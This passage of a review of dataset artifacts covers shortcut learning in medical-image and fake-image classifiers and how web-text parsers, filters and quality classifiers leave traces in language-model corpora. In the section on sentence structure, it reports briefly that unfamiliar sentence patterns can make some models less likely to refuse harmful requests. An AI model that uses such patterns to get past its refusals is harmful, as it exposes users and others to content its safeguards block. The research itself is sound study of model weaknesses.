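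The file properties alone separated scans with and without tumours at a reported balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.959. The best image networks scored 0.989, and ResNet-50 scored 0.967. These networks don't receive file properties, but the pixels they receive may carry traces of the same processing. A high score on this dataset therefore can't show whether a network has learned what a tumour looks like.

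Removing duplicate images doesn't remove the link between source and label. Of the 1,600 test images, 460 had a near-identical copy in the training set. After Vangala and colleagues removed the duplicates, the networks' average balanced accuracy on all four classes (three tumour types and no tumour) rose by 0.009. A developer might wrongly take the stable score as a sign that the dataset was sound.

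Some evidence suggests that the networks learned more than how to identify the source. Average balanced accuracy was only 0.030 lower on 559 scans that were not in the training dataset, all from SARTAJ, one of the three older collections. The strongest network lost accuracy mostly in distinguishing types of tumour, not in recognising tumour-free scans. But SARTAJ had also contributed to the training data, so this is not a test on a new source.

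The researchers got a very different result when they ran the same file-property classifier on a collection of children's chest X-rays. It scored 0.992 when trained and tested on different parts of the training set, but only 0.496, no better than guessing, on the official test set. The shortcut didn't carry over from the training data to the test data, so in this case the official test could expose a model that relied on it.

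### Real and generated images

By definition, cameras supply all the real images in the training data for detectors of AI-generated images, and generators supply all the fake ones. The two groups often differ in format and size too, because photographs from the web are mostly JPEGs of many sizes, while researchers often save generated images in a lossless format such as PNG and in a few fixed sizes. JPEG compression discards some detail from each small block of an image, which leaves a pattern in the pixels that remains even after the file is converted to another format.

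Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues found in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) that detectors trained on GenImage, a large dataset of real and generated images, relied on differences in compression and image size. After they removed both differences from the training data, accuracy on images from other generators rose by more than 11 percentage points for two types of network.

A detector that relies on compression traces is easy to fool, because anyone can save a generated image as a JPEG. Traces that the generator leaves in the pixels are better evidence, but they are hard to separate from compression traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed the same way at high quality. The networks still retained about as much information about compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. They suggest that the generator had reproduced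 processing traces from its training images, so saving every file in the same format may not remove all differences in file history.

They also found that sensitivity to such traces can help a detector. Networks trained on the versions of ImageNet with strong compression correlations were noticeably better at recognising generated images than one trained on the original. The network trained on the original was right only 57.3% of the time on average. It is also unclear what the better networks detected. If the real and generated test images had different file histories, a network sensitive to compression would score higher without being any better at recognising what a generator produces.

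### Adding outside cancers to a screening set

Screening programmes have plenty of normal mammograms but few suspicious ones, so researchers may want to add cancers from other collections. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with a Canadian dataset of 5,997 screening exams, 149 of them suspicious, and added abnormal cases from the Chinese Mammography Database and CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film. Neither added collection has any normal exams, so every negative came from the Canadian dataset.

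The researchers froze an encoder already trained on mammograms and trained only a linear classifier on its output. They tested each version on the same held-out Canadian exams, then on a test set that also included held-out positives from the outside collections.

| Positives in the training set | AUC, Canadian test set | AUC, mixed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian only | 0.737 | – |
| Canadian and Chinese | 0.644 | 0.653 |
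| Canadian and CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| All three | 0.620 | 0.648 |

Adding positives made the classifier worse every time. At a fixed threshold, it found 66% of the suspicious Canadian images before and 53% to 55% afterwards, while the share of normal images it cleared stayed at 63% to 66%. All three drops in AUC were statistically significant. But a fifth of the 149 suspicious exams is only about 30, and the significance test treated the four views of each exam as independent, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

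Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues then used the same encoder to test whether a classifier could identify which dataset an image came from. They had prepared all the images identically, adjusting the brightness range, cropping to the breast, blacking out the background and making every breast face the same way. The classifier still identified the correct dataset for at least 98.8% of the images from each collection, with an average AUC of 0.9998. File headers can also reveal a mammogram's source, as the section on testing a labelled dataset explains, but this classifier used only the pixels.

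### Source shortcut or different cases

The researchers conclude that the added positives taught the classifier to detect an image's source instead of disease. That shortcut would be useless on the Canadian test set, where every image has the same source.

But the added cases also differ medically. The Canadian positives are exams that a screening programme found suspicious, often because of subtle signs. The outside cases are lesions that doctors had already biopsied, many of them clearly visible. A classifier trained mostly on obvious lesions might miss subtle ones even if all the images came from the same machine. The researchers mention this difference, but their experiment changes the source and the type of case together, so it can't separate their effects, and the origin test shows only that a source shortcut was available.

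The mixed test results are hard to reconcile with a strong source shortcut. If the classifier had learned to treat every outside image as positive, it would have ranked nearly all the outside positives above the Canadian negatives, with an AUC close to 1. The AUC on a mixed test set is an average of the AUCs for Canadian and outside positives, weighted by how many there are of each:

mixed AUC = (share of outside positives × their AUC) + (share of Canadian positives × their AUC)

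For the version with Chinese cases, the AUC was 0.644 for the Canadian positives and 0.653 for the mixed set. If the outside positives had an AUC of 1, they could make up only about 2.5% of the test positives. The same calculation gives about 3% for CBIS-DDSM and 7% for both collections together. The real shares were probably much higher, because the Chinese collection has 1,775 patients and CBIS-DDSM has 1,644 cases, and a fifth of either is far more than 30. If so, the classifier ranked outside positives above Canadian negatives only about 65% of the time.

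That is surprisingly low under either explanation, since obvious cancers should also be easy to rank. One possible reason is that the researchers ended training by keeping the version of each classifier with the best validation AUC. If the validation set contained only Canadian exams, this would have favoured a version that had not yet learned to use the source.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

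| Change to the experiment | Expected result if the source is to blame | Expected result if the type of case is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Add normal exams from the outside sources, in the same proportion as in Canada | Canadian AUC recovers | Canadian AUC stays low |
| Add obvious cancers from the Canadian programme's own machines | Little change | Canadian AUC falls |
| Add no cases, but give the Canadian training positives the contrast and grain of scanned film | Canadian AUC falls | Little change |

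The first would need another collection, because neither outside collection has normal exams. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues mention the RSNA dataset as a possibility, since its 8,000 cases include both normal and suspicious exams. Reporting the AUC for the outside positives separately would be even simpler, and would show directly whether the classifier treated an outside source as a sign of disease.

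A third explanation to test is that the classifier did worse because it was trained on suspicious Canadian exams less often. Each training step used 80 images, 20 of them positive, however many outside cases the researchers had added. The Canadian training set had only about 104 suspicious exams, so if most of the outside cases went into training, usually only one or two of those 20 positives would have been Canadian. Fixing the number of Canadian positives in each step would show whether this was the cause.

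## Turning web pages into text

A web crawler saves a page as HTML, the code that a browser turns into what a reader sees. A news article's HTML also contains the site's menu, a cookie notice, links to other stories and a copyright line. Developers who want to train a language model on the article have to separate it from the rest, and with billions of pages they have to rely on software and simple rules. Each choice of software or rule leaves a trace across the whole corpus. Developers choose differently, so these traces can reveal which corpus a text came from.

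### Parsers

Common Crawl offers both the HTML of each page and plain text that it has already extracted. The creators of C4 and Dolma, two widely used corpora, took the plain text. Others ran their own parser, a program that picks out the main text of a page. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three parsers behind large open corpora:

- **jusText** (Nemotron-CC) splits a page into blocks and judges each by its length, its links and its share of common words such as "the". It favours full sentences, so it tends to drop tables and computer code.
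- **Trafilatura** (FineWeb and RefinedWeb) tries to keep lists, tables and comments as well. It marks up tables with symbols but sometimes loses the contents of cells, and it strips the indentation from code.
- **Resiliparse** (DCLM) applies simple, fast rules. It separates table cells with spaces and sometimes merges columns.

Developers mostly chose an extractor for its speed or yield. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that DCLM's creators preferred resiliparse because it was eight times faster than trafilatura with equal benchmark results, while Nemotron-CC's creators preferred jusText because it gave them 28.6% more high-quality text. None of the corpora's documentation records how much formatting remained in the extracted text.

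Freeburg counted the documents with visible markup, such as bullets or heading symbols. The share was 4.0% in C4, 10.7% in Nemotron-CC, 21.5% in FineWeb and 27.2% in DCLM. The original count can't be repeated exactly because the necessary records don't exist, but new samples of C4, FineWeb and DCLM gave figures within one percentage point of the originals. In a collection of text from PDFs, the share was about 70%, because the models that convert PDFs mark headings and lists with symbols. A developer who pools web pages with PDFs therefore links heading symbols to the type of document, much as pooling scans from two hospitals links a scanner to a disease.

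The parser also affects which pages survive filtering. Li and colleagues ran all three parsers on the same crawled pages, then applied DCLM's filters to each result. Of the pages that survived with at least one parser, only 39% survived with more than one. In 7.6% of the larger web domains, a single parser accounted for at least 80% of the surviving pages. Some sites therefore enter a corpus largely because their page design suits the parser.

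Models trained on the three versions scored similarly on general tests, differing about as much as repeated runs do. Tables were an exception. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix in which 20% of the data came from pages with tables. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the models scored 11.9 with resiliparse, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText.

### Filters and deduplication

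Parsers leave some menus and notices in the text, so developers add rules that delete lines or whole pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, whose rules many later projects adapted. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists the main ones. The table compares three of them with rules from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) and *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web documents with images.

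| Corpus | Rule | Aim | Trace it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Delete lines that don't end in sentence punctuation | Remove menus | Headings and many list items disappear |
| C4 | Delete lines containing "Javascript" | Remove requests to switch it on | Sentences about the language disappear too |
| C4 | Drop pages containing a curly bracket | Remove code | Programming tutorials become rare |
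| RefinedWeb | Drop pages if menu-like lines hold over 5% of the words | Remove pages with little content | Short pages become rarer |
| mOSCAR | Delete blocks containing "copyright" or "©" | Remove footers | Passages on copyright law and some licence notices disappear |

Under RefinedWeb's rule, a page's template can determine whether the page is kept. If the rules flag 30 words of menu on a page of 1,000 words, RefinedWeb removes only the menu. On a page of 400 words, the same menu exceeds 5% of the text, so RefinedWeb removes the whole page. The effect of C4's curly bracket rule can also depend on the parser, because one curly bracket in leftover script is enough to remove an article that has nothing to do with programming.

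C4 also drops any page containing a word from a list of obscenities, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). This rule can remove medical or legal pages that use those words, along with the pages it targets.

Some developers have narrowed such rules. *CulturaX* (2023), a corpus in 167 languages, deletes a line of JavaScript only if the document has no others, because documents with several are probably coding tutorials. But it also deletes all short lines at the end of a document as likely footers, which could remove an author's signature or the last lines of a poem.

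Other rules leave some of the unwanted text in place. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that trafilatura sometimes missed footers such as "All rights reserved". An extra rule deleted these phrases from the last three lines only if the phrases made up more than 30% of the text. This changed 7.3% of the pages but left footers below the threshold in place.

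Developers also remove duplicates, so that a press release on 200 websites doesn't count 200 times. The software keeps one copy, often an arbitrary one, along with any traces of that site's template. When Li and colleagues combined the pages left after separate runs with each parser, a second round of deduplication removed another 7% to 8% of the text, probably because the runs had kept different copies of the same pages. Leftover menus can also cause errors by making two copies look different or two short, unrelated pages look alike.

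### Telling corpora apart

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested whether these choices make corpora recognisable, using the same kind of origin test that Liu and He ran on images. They compared seven corpora, all drawn from Common Crawl. They trained a small language model with 160 million parameters as the classifier, using 160 million tokens from each corpus, and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each.

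The classifier told C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb apart with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five corpora, its accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. A model with 25 million parameters did almost as well as one with 410 million, so detecting the differences doesn't require a large model.

The pairwise results suggest that the choice of parser affects how easily a classifier can tell two corpora apart, but that other factors matter too. The two hardest pairs to distinguish were C4 and Dolma (69.4% accuracy), which both use Common Crawl's own text, and FineWeb and RefinedWeb (75.5%), which both use trafilatura. But RedPajama-V2 also starts from Common Crawl's text, and the classifier distinguished it from C4 95.6% of the time. DCLM was the easiest to recognise, with accuracy of 97% or more against every other corpus. Mansour and Heckel attribute this largely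 to resiliparse, which often puts a blank line between sentences.

Mansour and Heckel studied C4 and FineWeb more closely. Two machine-learning researchers looked at examples from both datasets, then sorted 100 new texts by source and got 63% right. The classifier reached 87.4%, though it had seen far more examples. Mansour and Heckel then changed the texts in several ways, including rewriting them with GPT-4o-mini, and trained a new classifier after each change.

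| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, with the same format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten without instructions about format | 79.5% |
| Original words, without line breaks, list markers or extra spaces | 72.4% |
| Rewritten, with an instruction to avoid formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting clearly contributes a lot, since removing it lowered accuracy by 15 points, while rewriting every sentence lowered it by only 4. But the remaining 72.4% doesn't have to come from subject matter. C4 lacks headings and fragments that don't end in punctuation, while FineWeb still has them after its pages are turned into a single block of text. The 66.0% accuracy on text rewritten without formatting is better evidence of a difference in content, although the rewriting model may have preserved some traces of style.

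The signatures also appear in text generated by models trained on these corpora. Mansour and Heckel took three public models, each trained on a single corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected by a quality classifier). They generated 8,192 texts from each model, prompting it with one token each time. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right corpus, almost the same as its 89.76% on real texts. The models had therefore learned to reproduce whatever made their corpus recognisable, most likely including DCLM's blank lines.

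In a related test, they classified texts generated by two models trained on known mixtures of sources such as Wikipedia, books and code. The results let them estimate most of the proportions in each mixture fairly well. The main error was mistaking other Common Crawl text for C4, which also comes from Common Crawl.

### Whether the differences do harm

To find out how these differences affect a model's predictions, Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on each of the seven corpora and another on an equal mixture of them all, using 3.2 billion tokens each time. They then measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The table shows some of the results.

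| Text to predict | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on RefinedWeb | Trained on DCLM | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 37.4 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 47.3 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
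| Paloma (text from many fields) | 55.9 | 54.3 | 47.6 | 42.2 | 41.2 |

On each of the seven corpora, the model trained on that corpus did best and the model trained on the mixture came second. The model trained on the mixture did best on WikiText-103 and Paloma, which were not among the seven. This is good evidence that training on a single corpus makes a model worse at predicting other text.

The perplexity gap between 54.8 and 32.3 is weaker evidence that artifacts are to blame, because the corpora also differ in subject matter, and mixing them changes both the range of subjects and the formatting. Perplexity counts every token, including line breaks, so a model that has rarely seen a blank line between sentences will do badly on DCLM even if it predicts the words just as well. Repeating the experiment with all formatting removed would show how much of the gap comes from line breaks.

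Perplexity also doesn't show how well a model performs tasks. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained two models that had the same average score on ten tests despite perplexities of 12.9 and 13.3. That gap is much smaller than the ones in the table, but Mansour and Heckel didn't test task performance. The clearest harm from a parser is still the loss of tables, which leaves content missing or scrambled rather than adding a recognisable style.

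How a parser writes headings may matter less than whether it keeps them. Freeburg deleted headings from texts and found that five models then predicted the following prose less well. Replacing the heading symbols with a different notation had no effect.

### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

A model can also learn to associate sentence structure with a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe structure as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. A model that has seen this pattern mostly in geography questions might answer "France" partly because of the pattern.

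To test this, they took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of facts in Wikipedia, covering 17 types of fact about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each type of fact its own sentence structure and kept the wording vague. For example, a sentence about a country has the form X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y. They then trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these sentences.

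In the tests, a model had to complete a pair using either the structure that belonged to that type of fact or one from another subject. Shaib and colleagues also paraphrased the sentences and replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech. The table shows the share of correct answers for the smallest and largest models tuned to follow instructions.

| Version of the sentence | 1B model, own subject | 1B model, other subject | 13B model, own subject | 13B model, other subject |
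|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell by about half with another subject's sentence, although the models had learned the same facts. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain this for the largest model, which got 84% right with a paraphrase it had never seen. Antonyms made almost no difference within a subject, so the meaning of the sentences had little effect on accuracy. But the models did badly with random words, which shows that the sequence of parts of speech wasn't enough.

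The experiment's design makes the association about as strong as it can be. Because the wording is vague, the form of the sentence is often the only clue to which fact the developers want, so we should expect a model to use it. The experiment shows that models can learn such a link and that a larger model learns it too, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training data creates one.

For more natural evidence, Shaib and colleagues used FLAN, a collection that converts older datasets into instructions by putting each item into one of a fixed set of phrasings. Each dataset has its own phrasings, so this conversion makes sentence structure correlate with the task. The researchers identified the phrasings a model answered correctly, then tested variations of those and of the ones it got wrong.

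When synonyms were used in a task about the mood of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on variations of the successful phrasings and 0.48 on the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both, and 0.84 and 0.81 on a task about logical relations between sentences.

These gaps are hard to interpret because a slight variation of a phrasing that worked is likely to do better than a variation of one that failed, whatever the reason for the failure. Shaib and colleagues note that OLMo-2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the data, and they tested no reasoning models. They also report that unfamiliar sentence patterns can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

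### Training with the source attached

Developers usually discard a page's address before training, so a model has to work out from the text itself what kind of source it is dealing with. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a formula, using a corpus with only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit:

p(next word | text so far) = sum over sources of p(next word | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

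Suppose the next word is "lol" 2% of the time on Reddit and never on Wikipedia. After a neutral sentence that is equally likely to come from either, a model should give "lol" a probability of 1%. After several chatty sentences that make Reddit 95% likely, it should give 1.9%. Anything that helps identify the source improves the prediction, so ordinary training rewards a model for using formatting and other artifacts to identify it.

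Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a model gets the source directly. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", above each document. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way had an average test score of 56.7, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. An ordinary model trained on 50% more text also scored 56.7.

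When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, the score was still 56.7, so the names themselves didn't matter. The benefit seems to come from knowing which documents belong together, and an artifact such as a page template could also reveal that.

The model also learned to associate websites with different kinds of text. Without worked examples, it answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site appeared above the question, and 53.6% when the address was for 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic. This had a weaker effect on a model trained without addresses, perhaps because addresses also appear in ordinary web text.

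The size of the training benefit is less certain. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, couldn't reproduce the benefit with Gao and colleagues' method, although they used different data and tests. Full page addresses did help, letting a model match an ordinary one with 40% less text, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9 and 46.7. That would make sense if a model needs a longer passage to infer the kind of source.

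Full addresses also introduce a shortcut. *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), points out that the end of an address often summarises the page, so a model can predict some of the page's words by copying them from the address. This makes training look faster than it is. The website's name alone still raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.2, compared with 47.7 for the full address.

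More detailed labels may work better than addresses. *KoCo* (2026) trained Gao and colleagues' model further with richer descriptions of each document, which raised its average score on a different set of tests from 52.4 to 53.5. Further training without labels lowered the score from 52.4 to 51.6.

Fan and colleagues also looked for information about sources in the models' internal activity by training small classifiers on it to identify which of 13 journalists had written a newspaper article. *Beyond URLs* reports that this was easy from the later layers, and that in a middle layer accuracy was lowest for the ordinary model and among the highest for the one trained with addresses. The articles in this test carried no addresses, so training with addresses had made the model better at representing an author's style from the text alone.

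## Filtering web text with quality classifiers

Even after extraction and rule-based cleaning, a web corpus contains many pages that are of little use for training a language model, such as advertisements and spam. Developers therefore often rank documents with a quality classifier and train mainly on those with high scores, much as they use CLIP scores to choose image-caption pairs.

Nobody can label billions of pages by hand, so the classifier has to learn from a stand-in for quality. The usual procedure has four steps:

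1. Choose a reference set, a small collection of texts to treat as good. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, this was Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For DCLM, it was instructions with AI-written answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the reference set from a random sample of ordinary web text.
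3. Score every document in the crawl with it.
4. Keep the top share, for example the best 10%.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from ratings instead of a reference set. The language model Llama-3-70B rated web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, and the classifier, a much smaller model, was trained to predict those ratings. A common cut-off is 3.

When a reference set is used, step 2 in effect tests which dataset a document came from, so any feature that distinguishes the reference set can raise a document's score, even its length or the software that extracted it.

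### What the score measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple and the University of Oxford first posted in 2025, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign after training on equal numbers of reference and web documents:

s = r / (1 + r)

Here r is the document's probability in the reference set divided by its probability in ordinary web text. If the two probabilities are equal, r is 1 and the score is 0.5. A document that would be unusual in the reference set can still score highly if it would be much more unusual in ordinary web text.

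Suppose two documents have the same content, which is half as likely in the reference set as on the web. One of them has a question-and-answer layout, which appears in 60% of reference texts and 2% of web texts. If layout and content are independent within each collection, we can multiply their ratios:

| | Content ratio | Layout ratio | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the layout | 0.5 | 0.60 / 0.02 = 30 | 15 | 0.94 |
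| Without the layout | 0.5 | 0.40 / 0.98 = 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Based on content alone, both documents would score 0.33. Without the layout, a document would need content about 37 times as likely in the reference set as on the web to score 0.94.

Layout and content are rarely independent. If web pages with this content already tend to use a question-and-answer layout, the layout adds less information and the gap between the two scores shrinks.

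### Exam questions in the top 5%

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, describes a test of four quality classifiers. The researchers mixed 35 benchmark items, each with its question and solution, into 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with each classifier. DCLM's classifier put all 15 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and all 10 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked these items highly. The team's own classifier, trained on ratings of general qualities such as accuracy and grammar, did not favour them much.

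Solved questions resemble DCLM's reference set, which probably explains their rank. But these questions differ from ordinary web pages in both content and layout, and the researchers didn't test the same information written as plain prose.

This preference matters for benchmark scores because test questions often leak onto the web. If developers keep only the top 5% of documents and every leaked item is among them, those items become 20 times as common in the text that remains. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, reports that 27.7% of MMLU's questions are contaminated in DCLM's filtered corpus. Most benchmarks were more contaminated there than in an unfiltered crawl from 2025, although GSM8K was less contaminated. The filtered corpus is also larger and covers a decade of crawls.

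Leakage may not have inflated results much, either. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, a model trained on that corpus did slightly better on the uncontaminated part of two heavily contaminated benchmarks.

### Better test results without a closer match

To test whether filtering makes a corpus more like the reference set, Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on different top-scoring shares of RedPajama-V2, using five reference sets. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally improved as they kept a smaller share.

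They also measured how well each model predicted the reference set. For every reference set except ARC-Easy, predictions improved with mild filtering and then got worse as the filter became stricter. When the reference set was OpenOrca (instructions with AI-written answers) or KnowledgePile (informative web text), strict filtering could produce a model that predicted the reference set less well than one trained on unfiltered text.

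The formula explains this result because a high r requires a document to be unlike ordinary web text. A strict filter therefore favours documents that resemble only the least web-like part of the reference set. The researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by score and found that stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top group but made predictions of the bottom group much worse. The top group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy, which helps explain why test results improved.

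For comparison, another method chose web documents whose overall mix matched OpenOrca. Models trained on these documents predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the filtered data, but their test accuracy was lower. At least for OpenOrca, matching the reference set and doing well on tests are therefore different goals.

Nait Saada and colleagues also argue that filtered text can be better than the reference set. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl, then used that selection as a new reference set to select the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. But the new reference set was also filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that filtered web text is better than a carefully curated collection. It could just mean that a strict filter works better than a loose one.

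### Length and the choice of negatives

OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier that used them as its reference set learned to favour short documents. Nait Saada and colleagues restricted the length of the OpenOrca texts, but the bias disappeared only when they also chose shorter web documents as negatives. A classifier trained with KnowledgePile didn't have the bias, so the bias came from the choice of texts rather than the method.

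The negative examples may also have caused problems in work on Arabic text. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues trained one classifier to tell Wikipedia from Common Crawl's own plain text (*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, 2025). They tested it on 50 pages in the same plain-text format, which people had labelled good or bad. It was right 94% of the time but identified none of the good pages.

This is more likely to have happened because Wikipedia alone was too narrow a reference set than because the classifier had learned to treat the format as a sign of low quality. The published scores imply that only three of the 50 pages were good, and the classifier also found just 2 of at least 22 good pages among those extracted with trafilatura. Another classifier, with a broader reference set and different negatives, found 22 of the good trafilatura pages and made only four errors on that format.

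### Whose writing an early filter preferred

GPT-3's quality filter favoured long documents. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. In a sample of opinion pieces, doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 percentage points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5 points. Subject mattered more, with articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than articles about food.

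Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also tended to score higher. Each effect was small. For example, a school in an area with twice the home values scored about 1 point higher, other things being equal. Together, school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation in average scores. The filter had no information about a school's location, so it must have used features of the writing that vary with location.

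The scores did not agree well with other measures of quality:

- Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between articles from reliable and unreliable news sites.
- For essays from an English exam, the correlation with the graders' marks was only 0.12. The question a candidate had answered predicted the score far better.
- Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction.

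A filter that scores an article's quality by its subject is using a shortcut. But these results cover only the filter's scores, because the researchers didn't train a language model on the articles it rated highly.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

Comparing existing documents can't fully separate style from content, because people write about different things in different ways. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, therefore used the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told the model to keep all the facts, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each document with three classifiers that rate educational value.

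| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten documents that passed a cut-off of 3 after scoring 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the results section gives 6% and attributes the higher figure to NemoCurator Mixtral, so 6% is probably correct. The results section also doesn't specify whether these percentages are of all documents or only those that originally scored 2 or less.

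The effect was not limited to a few subjects. In a separate test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

### Does rewriting improve the text?

A rewritten document might deserve its higher score. When Llama-3-70B rated pages for FineWeb-Edu, its instructions were to award points for coherent, well-organised writing as well as educational content. A classifier trained on those ratings should therefore score a messy page higher after someone tidies it up.

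The paper's three published examples suggest that this isn't the whole explanation:

| Document | Score, original | Score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a classroom activity on binary code | 4.17 | 4.15 |
| Review of a tea with chocolate chips | 0.52 | 2.76 |
| Blog post inviting readers to write haiku | −0.04 | 1.79 |

The rewritten tea review has the same brewing times and flavours as the original, but it adds a heading and uses the third person. It is hardly more useful to a schoolteacher, yet its score rose by more than two points, which suggests that the classifier gives higher scores to encyclopaedic style.

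Three examples can't show how much of the average increase comes from style alone. The rewriting model also didn't follow its instructions perfectly. It added a claim that the reviewer had brewed the tea three times in one day and a sentence recommending the binary activity to teachers.

A stronger test would have people rate both versions without knowing which was the original. If their ratings stayed the same while the classifiers' scores rose, the classifiers would be relying on a shortcut. Rewriting the documents in another clear style, such as that of a well-edited personal blog, would also show whether the classifiers give higher scores to clear writing in general or to Wikipedia's style in particular. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report neither test, so they have shown that rewriting raises the scores but not how much of the increase does not reflect better quality.

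### Human ratings and the labelling model

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, which they used as the labelling model. The researchers conclude that much of the problem begins with the labels used to train the classifiers.

The 0.77-point gap probably doesn't apply to web pages in general. The researchers picked documents whose scores had changed the most after rewriting, then took equal numbers at each score the labelling model gave. Most web pages score low, so this sample had an unusually large share of high scores, which are more likely to be overestimates.

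A labelling model can also give scores that are too high and still put documents in the right order. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Gemma-3-27B-IT was among the worst at matching people's exact scores but relatively good at ranking documents as people did. The language of the instructions can shift the scores too. When AlOtaibi and colleagues translated FineWeb-Edu's instructions into Arabic, their labelling model gave lower scores than with the English version.

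If a quality classifier's scores all shift by the same amount, developers who keep a fixed share of documents can ignore the shift, and those who use a fixed cut-off can adjust the cut-off. Neither approach corrects a classifier that scores one style too highly, because that error changes the ranking of documents.

### The dispute over what "quality" means

Defenders of quality classifiers can reply that a filter only has to improve the model trained on the filtered text. On this view, it doesn't matter whether people agree with the scores or whether the classifier bases them on layout.

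*Organize the Web* (2025) provides some support for this defence. It trained models with a billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same corpus and tested them on nine benchmarks. The average score was 51.6 without a quality classifier, 54.2 with FineWeb-Edu's and 55.1 with DCLM's.

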